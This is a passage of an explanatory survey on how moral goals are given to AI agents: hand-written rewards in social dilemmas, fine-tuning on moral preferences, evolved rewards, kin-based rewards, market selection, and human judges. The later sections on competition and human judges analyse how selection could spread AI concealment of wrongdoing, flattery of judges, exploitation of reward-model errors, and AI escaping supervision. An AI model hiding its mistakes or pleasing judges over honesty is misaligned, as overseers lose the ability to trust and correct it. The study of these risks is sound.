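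The researchers then tried the models on four new games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The deontological model almost always kept to its norm. The utilitarian model cooperated whatever the game, including one where the players had to defect to get the highest total. It had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total in the prisoner's dilemma, rather than to maximise the total in any game.

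It may have learned even less than that, because "action3" was always the cooperative move in the new games, and a model that always chose the lower-numbered action would have got the same results. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the models' behaviour changed, because training had tied each label to one of the moves. The deontological model can't have been relying on the label alone, since it mostly defected after its partner defected, but it hadn't fully separated the principle from the labels either.

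The utilitarian model satisfied the deontological norm as well as the deontological model did, because an agent that always cooperates never betrays anyone. An observer who saw only this behaviour could not tell which theory the designers had used. The choice of theory may still matter in practice, because the agent must know both players' payoffs for the utilitarian reward but only the partner's last move for the deontological one.

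Moral training can also create the weakness predicted in the table. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier work showing that ethical constraints can make language models more cooperative but also easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

### Teaching by worked examples

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, also started from a written theory, but used it to produce example answers instead of rewards. They computed the best strategy for each of two characters from economic theory. *Homo economicus* maximises its own payoff, and *homo moralis* also gives weight to how it would fare if everyone acted as it does. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 400 worked solutions for each character, all from a sequential prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move.

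Before this training, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time after the other player cooperated, compared with 31% for people in an earlier experiment, and its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. Describing the selfish and moral characters in the prompt did not produce consistent behaviour. After fine-tuning, the selfish version never returned cooperation, while the moral version cooperated 89% of the time after cooperation and 6% of the time after a defection.

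The moral version was also sensitive to the payoffs. In one game, mutual cooperation earned each player 45 points, while betraying a cooperator earned the traitor 90 and left the victim with 10. The moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time. Because each player was equally likely to move first or second, a population that always returned cooperation would average 45 points, and one that always betrayed the first mover would average 50. Betrayal therefore passes the test of what would happen if everyone did it, and the utilitarian reward would favour it as well. The model's behaviour was consistent with the theory, but many people would see this result as a reason to doubt the theory.

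Some of GPT-4o's earlier tendencies remained after the training. When Lu and colleagues estimated the moral version's preferences from its choices, the weight on the moral test was 0.41, fairly close to the intended 0.5. But they also found a strong aversion to earning more than its partner, which GPT-4o had before the training and which the worked solutions did not include. The selfish version always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs implied that, in the game just described, cooperating would earn about 28 points and defecting about 50. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was the best move.

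The differences between the two versions carried over to other subjects. In dilemmas about self-driving cars, both favoured saving the larger number of people, but only the selfish version became less willing to buy such a car when its family would be riding in it. When the models set prices for competing firms under a prompt that encouraged collusion, all of them charged more than the competitive price, but the moral version charged the least and the original GPT-4o the most. These results are better evidence of a general change than those from the four new games, because pricing and car crashes look nothing like the training examples.

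### Rewards for reasoning about dilemmas

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2025) criticise earlier work for relying on games. They argue that the training and test games in Tennant and colleagues' study were so similar that it is hard to show the model had generalised, and that rewarding only the final move ignores the reasoning behind it. They instead used dilemmas described in words. In one, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, and must decide whether to kill him.

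An and Du's dataset has 680 dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each one as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and An and Du treated the action it chose under each theory as that theory's correct answer. They kept the 171 dilemmas in which these answers differed. For each theory, they trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, on 119 of these dilemmas and tested it on 50 others.

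The model's reward was 3 points for choosing the theory's action, −1 for choosing the other, and −3 if its decision was unclear. It also got 0.3 points for each word in its reasoning that was on a list associated with the theory, up to 2 points. Choosing the theory's action was worth 4 points more than choosing the other, so the points for vocabulary could not make up for the wrong choice.

The table shows how closely the model's choices on the unseen dilemmas matched each theory. Each score measures the model's agreement with one theory relative to the other two, not the percentage of correct answers. The three scores add up to 1, so a model with no preference would score about 0.33 on each.

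| Target theory | Before training | Best score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The utilitarian result is impressive for 119 examples. The deontological score peaked halfway through training and then declined. Training for virtue ethics only lowered the score, which An and Du think is because the model already leaned towards virtue ethics. They also picked the best score for each theory by checking the 50 test dilemmas during training, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new dilemmas.

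The claim that the model learned to reason is weaker, because the program checked its reasoning only by searching for certain words. The answers also depend on how Claude interpreted each theory. Claude treated killing the wounded soldier as the utilitarian choice, but many utilitarians would defend the rule against killing the wounded because it saves many lives when armies follow it. A builder who writes "utilitarian" into the goal still has to choose a version of utilitarianism, or let another model choose one.

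### Whose morality the agent learns

One objection to all of these methods is that the designer supplies the moral content and the agent learns only how to behave. In the population study, one of the antisocial types was a deontological agent with its penalty changed from −5 to +5, so that it got a bonus for betraying cooperators. The same algorithm trains both agents, and nothing in the learning process favours the moral one. Antisocial goals can even be easier to learn, since agents that tried to minimise the total payoff settled on a strategy sooner than the utilitarians did.

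In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) accept that the principles come from people and regard this as a strength. They argue for combining explicit principles with learning because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Rules are easy to inspect, but they leave gaps and can conflict. In one of Asimov's stories, a robot gets stuck because any movement would bring it closer to breaking one law or another. Pure learning adapts better but offers no guarantees, and an agent that infers its values from human behaviour may pick up values that nobody has stated or checked.

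A written reward avoids some of these problems. Anyone can read the formula and object to it, which is much harder with values a model has learned from thousands of human ratings. An agent that adds up rewards also doesn't get stuck like Asimov's robot, because one action usually has a higher total than the others. But setting the weights still involves a conflict between principles, as it did for the mixed agent.

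The reply succeeds if the aim is a machine that behaves well by a standard people have chosen. It doesn't make the original proposal work, because in the hybrid approach a person still defines the goal. The agent learns how to pursue that goal among others who are also learning, and the deontological agents' choice of partners shows that it may do this in ways the designer would reject.

Writing the goal was also unusually easy in these games because one of the two moves was already called cooperation, so a program could check whether an agent had defected against a cooperator. For an agent that gives medical advice or negotiates a contract, somebody would first have to decide what counts as defecting. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reward designed for each training environment. They hope that values learned in one environment will carry over to others, but the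 utilitarian model's results give only limited support for that. In the abstract of a keynote talk, Tennant says the hybrid method produces agents that "internalize moral goals" instead of merely following rules, but a model that cooperates even when cooperation lowers the total payoff has not internalised the utilitarian goal.

The hybrid paper also leaves open who should choose the values, a question it places beyond its scope. It treats the values as interchangeable parts that the user of a system can supply. One way to reduce the designer's influence is to let other people supply part of the goal. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) proposes combining written rewards with learned reward models, which are usually trained to predict how people would rate an agent's behaviour.

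## Goals left to selection or to human judgement

Whoever writes a reward by hand has to decide in advance what the agent should value. A builder can instead leave that decision to evolution, competition, or people who judge what the agents do. These methods don't start from a moral theory, but somebody still influences what the agents come to value, often without meaning to make a moral choice.

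### Evolving the reward itself

Tennant and colleagues wrote their agents' intrinsic rewards by hand, whereas Wang, Hughes and colleagues evolved theirs in a DeepMind experiment, described in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2019). Each agent learned by reinforcement during its lifetime, from the points it earned in a game plus an intrinsic reward. Selection changed the formula for the intrinsic reward more slowly, over many games.

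The formula was a neural network with only two hidden neurons. It converted the points that every player had recently collected into a bonus or penalty for the agent. An agent could therefore evolve to enjoy other players' success, to resent it or to ignore it. Fitness depended only on the points from the game, so agents gained nothing by evolving a reward that was easy to satisfy.

Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played one of two games for 1,000 steps. In Cleanup, they collected apples from a field, but the apples stopped growing if too much waste built up in a distant reservoir. Agents earned nothing for cleaning and had to leave the apples to do it. In Harvest, apples grew back only where other apples remained nearby, so a group that picked everything quickly had nothing left. Agents could also give up 1 point to make another player lose 50.

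| Intrinsic reward | Who played together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random agents | Total of about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| None | Agents with similar records of cooperation | No better |
| Each agent had its own evolved network | Random agents | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Each agent had its own evolved network | Agents with similar records of cooperation | Very high in both games |
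| All five players shared one evolved network | Random agents | Equally high |

Agents with random partners and separate networks evolved selfish rewards. Grouping cooperators together made altruistic rewards worthwhile, as Hamilton's rule would suggest. But it didn't help agents without a reward network, which still learned only from their own apples.

To bring cooperators together, the program had to identify them. In Cleanup, it counted the steps an agent spent cleaning. In Harvest, it treated agents that earned less than the group average as cooperative, so it could misclassify an unskilled agent as a restrained one. Wang and colleagues point out that agents can't normally observe honest signals of this kind.

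The shared reward networks avoided the problem. They formed a separate population, and all five players in a game received the same network. An agent's learned behaviour still spread according to its own score, but the reward network spread according to the group's total. A network that encouraged selfish behaviour could not benefit from exploiting generous players, because every player had the same network.

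Wang and colleagues think evolved rewards also help with the delay between a selfish act and its consequences. An agent has difficulty learning that picking an apple now contributes to an empty field hundreds of steps later. Selection depends on results over the whole game, so it can produce a reward that responds within a few steps of the act. This partly addresses the earlier concern about slow learning, although selection still takes many games.

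Different rewards evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' success rewarding. The network that evolved in Harvest was more complex, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too much. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage of evolving rewards rather than writing them by hand, since a designer can't always anticipate the right balance between self-interest and group interest.

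The researchers still chose the moral goal when they made the group's total the fitness of the reward network. This is the utilitarian reward from the previous section, applied to evolution instead of learning, and it likewise does not depend on how the total is divided. In Cleanup, agents' scores tended to be less equal than in Harvest even when the total was high. The researchers also limited the network's input to the players' points, so it could not evolve to respond to a broken promise.

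### The preferences that selection favours

Economic theory can predict which preferences would evolve if nobody chose a goal. In *Homo Moralis*, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) considered people who act on their preferences but reproduce according to their payoffs. They found that selection favours a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality in which people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

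They call someone with such preferences *homo moralis*. If *k* is the weight on morality, the value of an action is

(1 − *k*) × (payoff given what the partner does) + *k* × (payoff if the partner did the same)

When *k* is 0, the agent is selfish. When *k* is 1, it does what would give the highest payoff if everybody did it. Alger and Weibull relate this to Immanuel Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could will as universal law.

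In the running example, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 for any *k*, and defecting is worth 4(1 − *k*) + 2*k*, or 4 − 2*k*. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 1 + 2*k* and defecting is worth 2. In both cases, the two moves are equally good when *k* is one half, and cooperating is better when *k* is higher.

Selection leads to a *k* equal to the population's assortativity, which is how much more often agents meet their own type than they would under random pairing. Suppose a rare mutant plays differently from everyone else. If assortativity is 0.6, the mutant meets another mutant 60% of the time and an ordinary agent 40% of the time. Its average payoff is 0.6 times its payoff when its partner plays the same way, plus 0.4 times its payoff against the usual strategy. This is the *homo moralis* formula with *k* = 0.6. If the existing agents already choose the action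 that maximises this formula, no mutant can do better by acting differently.

In an earlier version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculated assortativity for several ways people meet. It is one half for siblings who inherit their values from their parents, and one quarter for half-siblings. It is 0.7 if schools teach different business values and 70% of graduates go into business with a former schoolmate, or if young men learn to hunt in their home community and 30% then move to a random one. With the payoffs of the running example, selection would make the business partners and the hunters cooperate, while siblings would be at the threshold for cooperation.

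The result depends on several assumptions:

- The population is large, and agents meet in pairs to play a game that is the same for both.
- Agents can't see one another's preferences, but they behave as if they know how common each type is.
- The agents can't change whom they meet.
- Mutation can produce a type committed to any possible strategy.

The theorem also identifies behaviour more than motives, since an agent that acts like *homo moralis* for some other reason does equally well. In the running example, an altruist who values the partner's points half as much as its own is also at the threshold, because it loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 2.

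Artificial agents may not satisfy these assumptions. If they can read one another's programs, as Danielson's could, their preferences are no longer private, and selection may favour something else. If they meet strangers at random, assortativity is zero, and *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that the theorem then predicts pure selfishness. Alger and Weibull also expect individuals to evolve different degrees of morality for different settings, so a person can be generous at home and selfish in an anonymous market. An agent that evolved among its own kind might likewise treat customers quite differently from other agents.

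It is also unclear whether *homo moralis* deserves the name. Alger and Weibull discuss an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which a visitor arrives in a country where everybody always plays move A. One version of the game has these payoffs for the row player.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **Plays B** | 1 | 0 |

The locals earn 0.5 when they meet each other. A selfish visitor plays B because that earns 1, and the local gets 2. A fully Kantian visitor plays A 60% of the time, since that would give the highest average payoff if everyone did it. Against this visitor, the local gets only 1.1 on average, so the locals would rather meet the selfish one. Alger and Weibull reply that the Kantian is more moral only in the sense of following a general principle regardless of the situation.

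A Kantian agent can also be indifferent to unequal outcomes. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Lu and colleagues, who fine-tuned a language model on preferences of this kind, note that a Kantian player offers an unequal split and accepts any offer. Someone equally likely to play either role gets the same average payoff from any split, as long as nobody refuses. In this theory, payoffs determine the right thing to do, and fairness and rights are not considered separately.

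Even the connection to Kant is loose. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes that this behaviour might be better called rule utilitarianism, which judges an action by the results of everyone following the rule behind it. Istrate wanted to know whether artificial agents could behave this way, and found that working out the best common strategy can be intractable even in symmetric two-player games. Agents may also do badly if several strategies are equally good and each agent picks a different one.

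One of Istrate's examples shows why a Kantian may need to act at random. Each of 20 agents can send its name to a referee, and an agent wins a prize only if it is the only one to do so. Nobody wins if all the agents send their names or if none do. The best common strategy is for each agent to send its name with a probability of one in 20, which gives a 38% chance that somebody wins.

*Homo moralis* might do better than the agents in Willis and colleagues' public goods game, where selection removed most collective users from groups of 64. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to groups by having the agent imagine that each other member independently copies its choice with probability *k*. If contributions are doubled and shared equally, contributing is worthwhile when *k* is above one third in a group of four, and above 0.49 in a group of 64. Both thresholds are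 below the one half that the prisoner's dilemma requires.

These preferences can evolve without anyone writing a moral theory, but in a simulation the programmer decides who meets whom, and that determines *k*. In the running example, setting assortativity to 0.4 produces defectors and setting it to 0.6 produces cooperators. This seemingly technical choice has much the same effect as choosing how much the agents should care about morality.

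### Rewarding help to similar agents

In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) put the result that evolution would be expected to produce directly into the reward. They gave each learning agent a string of made-up genes. An agent's reward was its own payoff plus its partner's payoff multiplied by the share of genes the two had in common.

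In their example, one agent has the genes 1111 and another has 1110, which gives a similarity of 0.75. The rewards in the running example are then as follows.

| Agent, partner | Own payoff | Partner's payoff × 0.75 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

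Cooperating earns half a point more than defecting, whatever the partner does. More generally, cooperating subtracts 1 point from the agent's reward and adds twice the similarity, so the agent gains by cooperating when similarity is above one half. The same threshold applies to relatedness and to *k*.

Rosseau and colleagues tested the reward with 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants. Each agent learned separately how to treat each opponent, without being told the opponent's genes. The agents came to cooperate with opponents above a threshold of genetic similarity and to defect against the others. The threshold changed with the cost and benefit of cooperating, as Hamilton's rule predicts. Without the similarity term in the reward, all the agents defected.

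This can produce alliances that don't divide agents into teams. With the payoffs of the running example, 111111 would cooperate with both 111100 and 001111, because it shares four of its six genes with each. Those two would defect against each other, because they share only two genes. Rosseau and colleagues hope that such conflicts will push agents to develop more advanced social behaviour.

In another experiment, agents couldn't recognise their opponents, so they had to treat them all alike. The researchers put 64 agents in eight communities, each with its own genes, and varied the number of connections between communities. Agents cooperated more when most of their neighbours came from their own community, as with Alger and Weibull's hunters.

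The match with Hamilton's rule is less exact than it looks, because relatedness measures only the similarity above what chance would produce. With two equally common variants of each gene, two random agents share half of their genes by chance, so their similarity is 0.5 but their relatedness is zero. A similarity of 0.75 is halfway from chance to identity, so it corresponds to a relatedness of one half. Natural selection would therefore favour neither move for the agents in the table, although the reward favours cooperation. The reward makes the agents kinder to strangers than evolution would, which may well be what a builder wants.

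The choice of game also matters. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a similarity of one half, two agents can settle into a pattern where one always cooperates and the other always defects, because neither would gain by changing. The exploited agent gets 2.5, because it values half of its partner's 5 points, and would get 1.5 by defecting too. The exploiter gets 5 and would get 4.5 by cooperating.

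The genes in these experiments affect an agent only by determining whom it cares about, so whoever assigns them chooses the moral content. A programmer could give every agent the same genes and produce utilitarians, or give two groups opposite genes and produce enemies. Rosseau and colleagues want to extend the method to populations that reproduce and compete for resources, and they mention earlier work by Abrantes and colleagues, whose agents learned to survive and reproduce under a similar reward. In a reproducing population, selection would determine which genes became common, but the programmer would still choose the measure of similarity.

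### Letting competition decide

AI systems may also evolve without anyone setting up an experiment. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour selfish AI. Selection needs only variation, inheritance and differences in success. AI systems vary, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and companies adopt whatever helps them compete. Systems that gain influence at others' expense would therefore tend to spread, even if nobody wanted them to.

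On this view, a moral constraint is a disadvantage because an unconstrained system can behave responsibly when that is useful and still take profitable actions that a constrained system must refuse. Ao and Wu (2026) summarise this argument in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that the development of AI looks more like the breeding of domestic animals than like natural selection. People bred dogs to be docile, and developers and customers can likewise select for obedience and a lack of aggression. Competition between companies doesn't change this if they compete to sell what customers want. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks, however, that selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems escaped human supervision and reproduced on their own.

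Boudry and a group led by Müller continued the debate in 2026. Pilgrim and colleagues say the disagreement is about the conditions under which AI systems would evolve and how far the process would go. They add that most of the arguments have been abstract, which makes it hard to tell how serious or near the danger is.

Their own market experiment gives some support to both sides. Charging agents for the length of their answers made them inaccurate, although nobody had selected for mistakes. Selection also worked quickly. In eight of that market's ten runs, all 20 agents descended from a single founder after only 25 rounds, which never happened in the neutral control. But the market that charged for mistakes produced accurate agents. Domestication therefore seems to work for traits that buyers can see and are willing to pay for. The comparison with dogs is less reassuring for traits such as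 honesty, because a system may be able to hide its dishonesty from the people choosing it.

Ao and Wu offer a different reason why moral AI might disappear. In their model, people choose an AI system to act for them in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. A "moral" system can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can cooperate or defect. Each person can see which system the other has chosen, but not the other's preferences. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation but don't want to be exploited.

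Suppose the payoffs are those of the running example, the extra satisfaction is worth 2 points, and 40% of people are conditional cooperators. Without moral AI, conditional cooperators don't trust strangers enough to cooperate, so everyone defects and earns 2 points. With it, they can show that cooperating with them is safe. In equilibrium, half of the conditional cooperators, or 20% of the population, choose the moral system.

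Selfish people also see the commitment and take advantage of it, now earning 2.4 points on average. Conditional cooperators with a moral system earn 1.8, and those without one earn 2.2, for an average of 2. If people with higher payoffs become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls. Once it reaches 25%, a moral system is no longer worth choosing, and people stop using one. Without moral AI, the share would have stayed at 40%.

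The moral system's constraint makes it useful, but the system still ends up destroying its own market. Ao and Wu found that a small chance of the constraint failing can make things worse, because it keeps the system attractive for longer while the share of cooperators continues to fall. Letting people refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained system can solve the problem by creating an equilibrium in which everyone, selfish or not, uses moral AI and earns the same. However, other equilibria still favour selfish people.

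This model leaves out a lot, including laws, reputations and repeated dealings, and assumes that human preferences change according to who earns more. Its most useful lesson for the dispute is that the outcome depends on whether people can avoid being exploited, and institutions can change that. If nobody sets a goal for AI, then buyers, companies and regulators influence its morality through what they pay for and allow, though few of them would see this as writing a moral code.

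### Using people as judges

A builder who doesn't trust the market could ask people directly. William Hibbard proposed something close to this in 2002 in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design*. He wanted human happiness to reinforce what very intelligent machines learn, and unhappiness to discourage it. He argued that controlling such machines by laws would fail in the same way as defining their behaviour by a fixed set of rules.

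The same idea works for evolution if people's ratings determine which agents reproduce. The judges can consider context and notice kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to list. They can also change their minds, whereas a formula is fixed. Many different people can act as judges, so the agents don't have to inherit one programmer's moral views.

Good judgement takes a lot of human time. Selection has to distinguish agents that differ only slightly, so one rating of each is rarely enough. Suppose judges approve of 60% of one agent's actions and 55% of another's. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes nearly 800 ratings of each. At one minute per rating, comparing the two agents takes about 26 hours.

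Rare misconduct takes even more work to find. If an agent does something terrible once in 1,000 actions, judges must examine about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Replacing the judges with a reward model saves time, but agents can then evolve to exploit the model's mistakes.

People also make mistakes that agents can exploit. Suppose an agent has done something wrong, and judges give it 6 points if it admits this, 8 if it hides it successfully, and 0 if they catch it trying to hide it. Hiding scores higher on average if judges catch fewer than one in four attempts. Selection would then spread concealment, even though every judge prefers honesty. Hibbard's proposal has the same weakness, because a machine that keeps bad news from people may make them happier for a while.

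Training can have this effect without any breeding. Pilgrim and colleagues cite El and Zou (2025), who fine-tuned agents to compete for an audience's approval and found that harmful behaviour increased as well.

Making the tests more varied may give agents even more reason to learn what the judges like, although variety seems an obvious remedy. If 10,000 training episodes are split evenly among ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can be useful in 1,000 episodes, but with 1,000 kinds that falls to ten. A habit of working out what the judges want can help in all 10,000 episodes either way. Real concern for people might also be useful everywhere, so variety doesn't have to produce flattery. But where concern for people and pleasing the judges lead to different behaviour, the score rewards pleasing the judges.

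When human judgement determines fitness, the agents' morality comes from the judges and from whoever selects them and decides what they see. A company that asks its customers will get different agents from one that asks the people its customers deal with. The builder no longer needs to define morality, but must decide whose approval counts and how to combine the judges' views when they disagree.

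### An agent that keeps searching

The builder could also leave the goal open and have the agent keep looking for a better one. Christopher Lang (later Santos-Lang) has long been interested in this kind of openness. His paper *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* appeared in 2002 and was required reading for a Yale course on machine ethics. In a 2011 note about it, he wrote that we have no more reason to be pessimistic about the morality of learning machines than about that of our own children. He added that the paper might explain why he encourages his children to work out ethics for themselves.

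In his later paper *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (2014), Santos-Lang explains what the search might involve. He distinguishes machines that improve towards a given goal from "gadfly" machines, which keep generating alternatives and never settle on a known goal. His example of a goal-directed machine is a trading program that randomly changes its rules, tests the old and new versions in a simulation and keeps the more profitable one. The part that makes the random changes is a gadfly. It prevents the program from getting stuck at a local maximum, but the program's goal is always profit.

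Gadflies are so unpredictable that builders usually put them inside larger systems that limit what they can do. Santos-Lang recommends modelling software on diverse teams, in which some members follow rules, some pursue goals, some look after those close to them and some challenge the others. He thinks such software should be capable of disagreements it can't resolve, much as a court needs both a plaintiff and a defendant.

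A search for better goals needs a way to judge them. If the builder supplies a fixed test, that test is the real goal, and the agent is only looking for ways to satisfy it. Without a test, the agent's goals will drift like the prompts in a neutral control. Santos-Lang's teams avoid a single test, but somebody still has to choose their members and decide how much influence each has.

*free agents*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, suggests that the agent itself could develop the test. It would first learn from its surroundings how to reason under uncertainty, then apply the same principles to its own values. Such an agent would be unsure what is right and would keep thinking about it. It would need an initial way to evaluate actions, and the moral scores that language models can already give to sentences might serve as one.

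The builder's influence would then depend on how much the starting point matters. The proposal suggests that agents with different starting points would converge to some extent, but leaves open how far and under what conditions. Experiments could test this by starting many agents with different values and comparing where they end up. If they reached similar conclusions, the starting values would matter little, although the agents might still share a mistake that came from how they had learned to reason. Whoever chose those values would have chosen much of the morality too if the agents ended up far apart.
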